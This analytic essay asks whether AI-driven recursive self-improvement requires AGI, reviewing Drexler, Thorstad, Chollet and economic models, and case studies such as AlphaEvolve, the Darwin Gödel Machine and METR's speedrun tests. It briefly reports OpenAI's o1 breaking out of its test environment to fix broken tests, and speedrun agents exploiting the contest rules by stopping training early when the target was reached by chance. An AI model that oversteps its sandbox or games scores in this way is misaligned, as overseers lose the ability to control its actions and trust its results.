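One could argue that a laboratory able to build any service that anyone asks for already has AGI, and that Drexler has only shown that AGI could consist of many systems instead of one.

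Drexler largely agrees. The subtitle of his report is "Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence", and he treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. In his model, the development services have this ability collectively, and no single service needs it. He also writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe AGI agents.

Whether an intelligence explosion requires AGI depends on what counts as AGI. If it has to be a single machine with the full range of human abilities, Drexler's laboratory does not need it. If a whole organisation can count, the term no longer marks a threshold, because a laboratory with human staff already has an open-ended ability to develop new services. The machines' share of that ability changes over time.

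Drexler's separation of research from applications also allows an earlier start than the word "comprehensive" suggests. Developing a good legal service requires somebody or something that can recognise good legal advice, but developing a better training algorithm doesn't. The services that do basic research could therefore form a closed loop while law, nursing and most other work still had no adequate service. Together they would be excellent at improving AI but far from general. They would need good tests of whether an algorithm was better, though tests with definite answers, in mathematics or programming, might be enough for a while. They would also have to exercise research judgement without broad knowledge, and Ngo's argument about shared abilities gives some reason to doubt that this is possible.

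### The forecast and the record to late 2026

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, a large language model. He had pictured separate systems for separate services. Developers instead train one such model on a very wide range of text, then adapt it to particular jobs with further training or instructions. The same model can write code, read a paper and propose an experiment, and models of this kind now do much of the work that AI companies have automated.

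This is the clearest error in the forecast, and it supports Ngo's point about shared abilities. It also weakens Drexler's argument that a general system would be harder to build than a set of separate tools. When he revisited the report in 2023, he conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, undercut that argument, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

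Drexler stood by most of the rest of his proposal. He now argued that a broad model makes specialists easier to produce, because developers can fit it to a narrow role with little extra work. He put this more strongly in 2025 in his online newsletter, *AI Prospects*, writing that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

Companies use these models in a way that is much closer to what Drexler described. A company runs many copies of a model at once, giving each a task, the necessary files and tools, and a limit on time or computing power. A copy can adapt to what it finds as it works, but the trained model generally stays fixed until the developers produce a new version. People and other programs check the results and decide what to keep. In February 2026, FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a commentary from an American think tank, predicted that the effective workforce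 of each leading US laboratory would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that nearly all of it would be software. Like Drexler's proposal, this forecast involves many workers inside an existing organisation.

The order of events so far also fits Drexler's proposal. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that AI is already speeding up the development of AI, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor unaided. This is a company's account of its own work, though the second claim isn't obviously self-serving. Whether the speed-up also began before AGI depends on how AGI is defined, since some people already apply the term to the best current models.

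We can learn less from the record about whether research skill *needs* breadth. Today's models gained both from the same training, but this may be partly for commercial reasons. A company can sell a broad model to millions of customers, so it has little reason to spend the same money on one that is good only at AI research.

Drexler's claim that general agents would offer little practical value now looks doubtful. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book about the dangers of AI, points out that companies are trying to make their models more like agents because customers want this. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. Drexler had joked that a component well optimised for its task would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", but o1 crossed the boundary to finish its task, not because it was distracted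 from it.

Ngo had worried that "service" might prove as vague as "AGI" once the technology became more powerful, and longer tasks make this a practical problem. A copy that spends ten minutes correcting a program is clearly performing a service. If a company gives one copy a month-long research project and lets it start and direct a thousand others, that copy is still performing a service by Drexler's definition, but it is also doing the job of Ngo's overseer.

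## Thorstad's argument that no runaway follows either way

Drexler's laboratory could automate every step of AI research and still slow down if each improvement took enough extra work to find. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks we should expect such a slowdown. He is willing to grant that machines may come close to human general intelligence, but he denies that runaway growth would follow.

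### The claim that Thorstad rejects

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that artificial agents will improve their own general intelligence, that this growth will accelerate for a sustained period, and that it will continue until machines are so far ahead of people that the machines control humanity's future. He uses the thresholds that the hypothesis's defenders give for how far ahead machines must be. For Chalmers, machines must be as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. For Loosemore and Goertzel, they must reach 100 to 1,000 times the human level.

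Exponential growth is often too slow to produce an intelligence explosion. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even doubling every two years, it would take about 20 years. Most authors therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

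Growth that starts this way may not last. World population grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, and that its defenders need very strong evidence. Showing that such growth is physically possible isn't enough. He argues that nobody has yet given good enough reasons to expect it, but he doesn't claim to prove it impossible.

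A reader disputed this burden of proof in a comment on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an outline of the paper on an effective altruism forum. The reader cited research suggesting that economic growth has been hyperbolic over the very long run, and thought that expecting this pattern to continue wasn't extraordinary. This is a fair reply, but population also followed a hyperbolic curve and later departed from it.

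### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The fish that live in shallow water and bite at anything are caught first, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

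Thorstad's example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry sustained the doublings only by increasing its research effort about eighteenfold.

There were about 21.5 doublings in 43 years, so an eighteenfold rise means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. In the toy model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so 2^(1/r) = 1.14 and r is about 5.

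That is far above 1, even though this is one of the best-known cases of ideas becoming harder to find. If research effort had doubled every time the transistor count did, each doubling would have taken about 43 per cent less time than the last. Effort actually grew by only about 7 per cent a year, because extra researchers and equipment cost money and chips couldn't do the research themselves.

### Difficulty against research effort

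Diminishing returns stop a runaway only if they outweigh the growth in research effort. The same reader made this point in reply to Thorstad, noting that improvements can speed up even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last.

Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles. But growth in research effort compounds too. At the Moore's law rate of decline, ten doublings make the next one 3.8 times as hard, while a workforce that doubles each time grows 1,024-fold. A closed feedback loop changes how much research AI supplies, and Thorstad says in a footnote that his claim about productivity concerns only what a fixed amount of research achieves.

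So the question is whether r is greater than 1 for AI, and evidence from chips can't settle that for software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that r is probably greater than 1, because AI software seems to improve faster than the research effort behind it grows. The data for such estimates are poor.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, built a model in which rising difficulty slows progress. *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) represents a scientific field as a pool of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each makes the most valuable set of discoveries that their limited effort allows. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and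 the third's 246.

Chollet then imagined an AI that uses each discovery to speed up its search for the next, while the value of successive discoveries shrinks by a constant factor. Its progress must fade towards zero, because the values can never add up to more than a fixed total, which limits the AI's research speed. His own simulation doesn't clearly support the constant factor. The second researcher achieved 39 per cent as much as the first, but the third achieved 79 per cent as much as the second. Chollet also allows that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remain, and we don't know how many remain in AI.

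### Hardware and intelligence

The Moore's law figures also matter for Thorstad's case against Bostrom, who describes the growth of intelligence like this:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half the effort for the next unit. He bases this assumption on Moore's law and advances in software.

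Thorstad replies that recalcitrance must have increased because the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold. The effort per *doubling* did rise, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per *unit*. In the early 1970s a doubling added a few thousand transistors to a chip, and by 2014 it added billions. The research needed per extra transistor therefore fell more than 100,000-fold, which is much closer to Bostrom's assumption than to Thorstad's.

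Thorstad's conclusion can still hold if intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, which is another of his reasons for doubt. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements.

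If designing machines were like playing chess in this respect, an intelligence explosion would never start, according to a post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. Intelligence would grow at a rate proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, so each doubling would take nearly twice as long as the last. According to the post, however, we can't know whether machine design works this way.

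Whether improvement is linear depends on the scale, however. On the chess rating scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Nobody knows which scale, if either, matches the ability to improve AI.

A research loop can also speed up without any single AI researcher becoming more intelligent. In the toy model, better software only increases the number of AI researchers. For this reason, the reader who replied to Thorstad thought the strongest argument for an explosion was economic. That argument relies on the falling price of a year's worth of research and needs no measure of intelligence.

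Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a sudden influx of AI researchers may be hard to use all at once, even though a shortage of researchers has usually been the bigger problem. Semiconductor companies had decades to organise their growing workforce, so the figure of 5 for r might not hold if the workforce doubled every few weeks.

### Research skill without general intelligence

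Thorstad argues only against explosive growth in general intelligence. He sets aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. The claim that a runaway could occur in AI research alone is also weaker than the one he disputes, and some of his reasons apply to it more than others.

Thorstad calls the decline of easy discoveries a "feature of problems, not agents", so it would affect Drexler's specialised services as much as an AGI. Bottlenecks may matter even more without AGI, because people would probably keep more of the research tasks, and by Amdahl's law those tasks would limit the overall speed-up.

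The physical limits Thorstad cites are less of an obstacle. The best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits restrict how fast hardware can improve, but a laboratory can keep improving its algorithms on the chips it already has, though training and experiments on those chips still take time.

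The burden of proof is also lighter, because a laboratory could make software a thousand times more efficient without producing anything as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice.

One of Thorstad's arguments even supports the view that AGI isn't required. Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose ability to design machines led to the computer, while an average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. If he is right, more intelligent people aren't always better at designing intelligent systems, which makes it more plausible that a machine could be good at it without much general intelligence.

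### Chollet and intelligence as a product of civilisation

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet instead argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, tools, books and other people. Building an AI takes a civilisation a long time, and no person could do it alone. Chollet thought a superhuman AI would be no more able than a person to build something greater than itself.

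The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, answers Chollet's essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Its best counterexample is Go. People developed their knowledge of the game over many generations, and no one could have reinvented it alone and then beaten the champions. The program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself, so a single system can sometimes overtake what a whole civilisation has learned.

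However, every game of Go ends with an exact result, which AI research often lacks. A new training method may look good in a small test but fail in a large one, and only an expensive experiment will reveal the failure. MIRI sees no sharp distinction between Go and more general problems, but the need for such experiments could still slow research greatly.

Chollet also claimed that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. In MIRI's reply, the author imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers, and guesses that progress would be about 50 times faster. Other limits would then absorb 95 per cent of the speed-up, but the acceleration would still be huge.

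The essay is stronger on feedback loops in general. Chollet pointed out that robots help to make better robots and that money makes more money, and neither process has exploded. He claimed that such systems usually improve linearly or level off. MIRI answers that the world economy has grown exponentially, which refutes the general claim. But MIRI broadly agrees that recent progress in science has been linear. Chollet put his view more moderately in a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but said that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

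His argument about civilisation works best against a lone machine. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, with the same papers and tools as its human staff, has something closer to a small society. Such a society might be inefficient. MIRI mentions a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. MIRI attributes their poor teamwork to the slowness of human speech, but AI researchers that exchange written messages could have some of the same trouble.

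### Vinding and the wider economy

Vinding applies a similar idea to machines that design machines. He doesn't think they would be a radical change, because people have always used their latest tools to make the next ones. He takes an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who described Intel in 2010 as a self-improving superintelligence made of people and computers. Intel's faster chips run better design software, which helps its engineers design even faster chips. But the company's growth slowed as it got larger.

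Vinding likewise thinks that if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, hardware production and energy would soon hold them back. Removing those limits would require progress across the whole economy, so he thinks the question is whether the economy can grow explosively. Its growth rate has risen sharply in the past, but he thinks recent trends in economic growth and hardware give some reason for doubt.

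Intel is a weaker precedent than it looks, because its chips sped up only part of the design work and the company couldn't copy its engineers each time a chip got faster. This left the feedback loop incomplete, and full automation would complete it. Slower growth in Intel's revenue also doesn't show that its chips improved more slowly, since sales depend on market size too.

His point about the wider economy is harder to answer, but it applies mainly to what happens later. A better algorithm can run on existing chips without new power stations, so software could improve greatly before energy or chip production stopped it. Vinding does not estimate how much.

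### Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe that AI will have profound effects, comparable to those of electricity, but that these will come gradually even if AI itself improves quickly. They presented this thesis in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" and restated it that September in their newsletter of the same name.

Their reason is that AI has to pass through several stages before it changes much. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's presentation of the essay, distinguishes new methods, the products people build with them, early adoption and the wider adaptation of society. Each stage has its own speed limit. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century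 technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

Development can be slow for similar reasons. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss products such as self-driving cars, whose makers can't correct failures until they happen in real use. That takes time, and many people don't want products tested on them.

On this view, neither AGI nor one laboratory's decision to automate its research would determine how fast the world changes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we might not recognise AGI even after someone had built it. They also think recursive self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI, and a better technical design can't remove them.

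AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this last step. The group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce systems so capable that today's judgements about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that a very capable system would still need permission to run a hospital or redesign air traffic control.

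A more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI research needs very little adoption. An AI company can use a new research tool the day it's finished, without waiting for doctors, regulators or the public. Slow adoption elsewhere might reduce the company's income and the data it gets from customers, but it wouldn't directly stop the research. They therefore have a good case that society would change more slowly than AI, but a much weaker one that AI research can't run away.

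Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* examines a scenario that clearly separates the two questions. In it, AI first automates research on its own software, where it can easily generate artificial training data, and only then spreads to other digital and physical work. A shortage of suitable data could delay the second step even if the first went quickly.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That view is still defensible if the term implies full autonomy, but not if it is used in its broadest sense. In June 2026, their newsletter described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". They had acknowledged in a footnote to the 2025 restatement that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement.

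## Programs that have improved AI systems without being general

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a program that had cut the training time of Gemini, the company's family of large language models, by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models. Those models were far from able to match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, so this case shows that AI can improve AI before anyone has built AGI. Showing that such improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion would take much more evidence.

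### Proposing, testing and keeping

AlphaEvolve and most similar systems repeat a simple cycle:

1. People supply a program to improve, a description of the goal and an automatic way to score results.
2. A language model reads the program and suggests a change.
3. The system runs the changed program and scores it.
4. It keeps the best versions, and sometimes a few odd ones that may prove useful later.
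5. It shows some of these to the language model, which suggests further changes.

A program can improve an AI system even if most of the changes it suggests are useless, as long as testing them is reliable and takes little compute. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve the code that trains a small language model. In about two days it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11 per cent (Cunningham and Shetty, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, 2026). The agent's own language model didn't have to learn anything, because the improvements accumulated in the code.

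AlphaEvolve uses two Gemini models, a fast one that produces many ideas and a stronger one that produces better ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the 1 per cent saving in training time came from the system's 23 per cent speedup of one important kernel, a small piece of code that a chip runs repeatedly, in this case to multiply large matrices. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power worldwide. These are the company's own figures, though it had already been using the scheduling rule for over a year when it published them.

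A large gain in one part of a system can produce a very small gain overall. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 per cent less time. If this saved 1 per cent of the training time, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5 per cent of it, and even an infinitely fast kernel couldn't have saved more than that. At the average pace of algorithmic progress since 2019, a 1 per cent saving equals about four days of progress.

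People also did some of the hardest work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the scoring program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. In Drexler's terms, people still provided guidance but no longer participated in each cycle.

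By May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) was describing AlphaEvolve as a core component of its infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next generation of its AI chips. It said AlphaEvolve had helped find better rules for managing a computer's fast memory in two days, a job that had previously taken people months.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, unlike AlphaEvolve, edits itself to a limited extent. It is named after the Gödel machine, the design Chalmers mentioned, which would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test.

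The system is a coding agent, a language model combined with software that lets it read, edit and run programs. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed, and the agent could change only the software around it. That software began with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a version of the agent from an archive, favouring versions that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen version examined the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. If the new agent could still edit code, the system added it to the archive.

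The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, while the original had solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features were quite ordinary, such as replacing part of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so no improvement could help with the next one. It did well at first, but its gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence that the feedback loop contributed to the result. The new features also helped a newer model that had not written them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent.

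A run took about two weeks, and the agent couldn't change the rules for choosing versions or keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could retrain its own language model, but they didn't try this because of the cost and complexity. Some later systems, such as Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

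### Automating the training of a larger model

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that improves a trained model instead of the software around it. The system automates post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The researchers applied it to one of the chip company NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which has 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training).

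In each of four rounds, eight AI workers received identical copies of the starting model and its training code. One worker left its copy unchanged, to measure how much results vary by chance. The other seven each tried a different kind of change, for example to the data or the training schedule. Another AI system then read the results and rewrote the plan for the next round. Nobody intervened between the start and the final submission.

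The workers had an internal test, and the system could also check a public leaderboard for a contest in logical puzzles.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system came eighth out of about 4,000 entries. In the third round, the workers raised the internal score sharply by training the model on equation puzzles, which had looked like its weakest area, but the leaderboard score barely changed. The planning system then stopped directing the workers to raise the internal score and looked for changes that would raise the leaderboard score, even if they lowered the internal one.

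People had already told the system, in its fixed instructions, to trust the leaderboard over the internal test. Shi and colleagues are therefore a little generous to regard it as a discovery when the system changed what it counted as evidence. The system also consulted the leaderboard between rounds, which makes the final score a less independent test than it appears. This was a single campaign with one model and one contest.

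Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that it was "nonsense" to think AI would start producing better and better AIs by itself. He argued that recursive self-improvement requires a system to improve its own training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world. His point about testing is strong, because a model can get better at logical puzzles without getting better at AI research. The hardware requirement seems too strict, because better software can speed up research on the same chips.

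### People and AI on the same problem

A gain of 1 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how much work people would have needed to achieve it. The NanoGPT speedrun allows a comparison with human work. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight standard chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than 2.

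METR (2026) interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. METR then gave six AI models the code for the 78th record, set in March 2026, which finished training in 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments.

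Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5 per cent, or a little over a second. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4 per cent. That estimate is very rough, and if each 1 per cent costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8 was cheaper.

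The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the ideas from the two best models worth accepting, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the other ideas exploited the rules, for example by stopping training as soon as it reached the target by chance.

People have contributed deeper ideas to the contest. The third record introduced Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which the developers of much larger models later adopted. Among the first 77 records, METR (2026) found four that listed an AI agent alongside a human contributor, and none of the four contained an idea as deep as Muon. But four is a small sample, and many recent human records weren't deep either. One of the agents also found that one of the code's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

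Newer models do much better on a related contest, which counts training steps instead of training time. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported tests of 18 models without internet access. The models started from code that needed 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reduced the count to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent and GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent.

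These results don't contradict METR's, because catching up with a record is easier than beating one that people have already improved many times. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. Most models came up with similar ideas, and the best ones did better because they ran their experiments more carefully. They repeated borderline tests before rejecting an idea, and they retried failed ideas after the rest of the code had changed. This care is part of the research judgement that people would have to keep supplying without AGI, according to the argument that an intelligence explosion requires it.

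METR tested AI working alone, so its results don't measure how much the same models would help a human contributor. METR expects people who use AI sensibly to outperform either people or AI alone, but it also cites earlier evidence that AI can make people less productive.

### Easy gains first

Cunningham and Shetty of METR explain this pattern by comparing AI research to picking apples. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones. Once it has cleared the low branches, a second robot of the same height is almost no use, but a second person would still help.

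In their model, the share of apples still on the tree is

λe^(−aA − hH) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH).

Here λ is the share within the AI's reach, A and H are the amounts spent on AI and on people, and a and h are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

Suppose that AI can reach 20 per cent of the apples, and that it finds those ten times as fast as people do for the same money. If the first $1,000 of human work picks just under 10 per cent of the tree, the results are as follows:

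| Budget | Picked by people alone | Picked by AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9.5 per cent | 12.6 per cent |
| $2,000 | 18.1 per cent | 17.3 per cent |
| $5,000 | 39.3 per cent | 19.9 per cent |
| $10,000 | 63.2 per cent | 20.0 per cent |

The best plan in this example is to spend about the first $800 on AI and the rest on people. A better AI can get further before it gets stuck, so each new generation brings a jump in progress, after which the pace depends on people again until the next one arrives. METR saw roughly this pattern in the speedrun, where the models usually made most of their progress early. In early 2026, Cunningham and Shetty thought that agents could add the equivalent of a week to a month of skilled human work to a well-studied problem before getting stuck.

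The model becomes a feedback loop if the robot grows taller by eating the apples. Cunningham and Shetty show that growth then sustains itself without human help only if

β × f(λ) > 1,

where λ is now the robot's height, f(λ) is how densely the apples hang at that height, and β is how much taller the next robot grows for each extra apple. Suppose that an extra 10 centimetres of reach yields enough apples to make the next robot 12 centimetres taller. The following increases are 14.4 and 17.3 centimetres, and they keep getting larger. If the first 10 centimetres lead to only 8 more, the next increase is 6.4, and all of them together never add up to more than 50.

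The robot's height represents only its ability to improve AI, so general intelligence isn't part of this condition. The condition depends on how many discoveries lie just beyond the reach of current systems, which nobody knows. General intelligence could still be necessary if the harder discoveries require it.

### Why none of them ran away

Nobody built these systems to start an intelligence explosion, and their developers stopped them after days or weeks, so the fact that none started one is weak evidence that no such system could. But running them longer probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, because in most of them the part that improved did little or nothing to produce the next improvement.

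| Case | What improved | What made the changes | Did the improved thing help to make later changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Google's code and chips, including the code that trains Gemini | Gemini models | Slightly, by making later Gemini models cheaper to train |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own software | The agent, with a fixed language model | Yes |
| A-Evolve-Training | A model that solves logical puzzles | Separate AI workers | No |
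| METR's speedrun | The code that trains a very small model | Six larger models | No |

Cheaper training doesn't by itself make the next Gemini model better at inventing kernels. Google could use the savings to train a more capable model, but a 1 per cent saving would improve it only slightly.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to a closed loop, but its language model is fixed, which limits how much the system can improve. Better tools only help the agent make fuller use of the model's existing abilities, so once the tools are very good, further changes to them are unlikely to help much.

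Another problem is that once an agent solves every task on a fixed test, it can't tell whether its next change is an improvement, so somebody has to write a harder test. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks change along with the agent. That might work for programming, where the computer can check the answers, but METR points out that testing a new training method in a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

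A fixed test also becomes less reliable as a system works harder to raise its score. The equation puzzles in A-Evolve-Training and the badly timed stops in the speedrun both raised a score without producing a better method. A loop that ran a thousand times faster would find such flaws proportionally faster. In all four cases, people set the final standard.

### Broad models doing narrow work

All four cases depend on large language models, which have very broad knowledge. These cases therefore show that AI can make some improvements to AI without being AGI, but they do not show that a narrow system could do the same, let alone start an intelligence explosion.

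This objection is right about narrow systems, and AlphaEvolve supports it. Google DeepMind had previously built AlphaTensor, which specialised in finding faster ways to multiply matrices. For 4-by-4 matrices, AlphaTensor improved on a method from 1969 only in binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve, a broader system, found a better method for complex numbers. This result fits Ngo's view of shared abilities better than Drexler's view of separate services.

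Narrow systems can improve AI too, but only in limited ways. Zhang and colleagues mention a learned optimiser from 2021 that helped to train itself. Such a program adjusts a neural network's parameters during training, but it can't read a research paper or identify a fault in the training data. Shi and colleagues similarly compare their AI workers with older software that searches a fixed list for the best settings. The AI workers rewrote the code that mixes the training data, which the older software couldn't have done.

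However, a system can have broad knowledge and still be far from AGI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could discuss almost any subject, but it solved only a fifth of the programming tasks in Zhang and colleagues' original agent. The objection therefore doesn't show that AI has to match people at nearly all intellectual tasks before it can help improve itself.

Shi and colleagues' workers had to understand data, training methods, software faults and unreliable measurements. These skills are varied, but they all belong to AI research. Learning about other subjects may still have made their language models better at reasoning, in which case a specialist model would reason less well. To find out, a laboratory could train one model only on programming, mathematics and AI research, train another on everything for the same cost, and give both the same research problem. None of these experiments made that comparison.

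## A 2026 economic model that separates research ability from broad ability

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and eight other economists, treats skill at AI research and skill at other work as separate quantities. In the model, self-sustaining acceleration (progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power) depends on research ability, not on broad ability. This result follows from how the economists set the model up, so it helps to build the model one step at a time.

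### Two feedback loops

Suppose a team of fixed size is improving an algorithm with an efficiency of 100 and adds 2 points a month, so efficiency is growing by 2 per cent a month. When efficiency reaches 200, the team has to add 4 points a month to maintain that growth rate. The rate rises if the team adds more than 4 points a month and falls if it adds fewer.

Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. Here the output is the rate of discovery (the points added each month) and the input is the efficiency already reached. Growth accelerates without outside help only if this self-feedback elasticity is greater than 1.

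Past discoveries raise the elasticity when they serve as tools for finding the next ones, and lower it when they use up the easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues take this part of the model from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. They report that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of AI algorithms have also put it below 1. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of their own and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

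A fixed team of people working alone would therefore slow down. AI adds a second loop, because better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds further improvements faster. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises AI ability by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in ability speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent, the whole loop is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Acceleration sustains itself if the two loops together exceed 1:

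self-feedback + (effect of ability on discovery × effect of efficiency on ability) > 1.

With an illustrative self-feedback of 0.5, the sum is 0.5 + 0.64 = 1.14. Each time efficiency doubles, its percentage growth rate rises by about 10 per cent. Without the AI loop, the sum would be 0.5, and the growth rate would fall by about 29 per cent with each doubling.

The earlier toy model is a special case of this one. It assumed that doubling software efficiency doubled the number of AI researchers that could be run, so the AI loop had a value of exactly 1 and any self-feedback above zero was enough for an intelligence explosion. This condition is equivalent to returns to research above 1.

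The sum can pass 1 while people still do some of the research. But the condition only describes one moment, and by Amdahl's law the tasks people keep can later bring the sum back below 1.

### Research ability and broad ability

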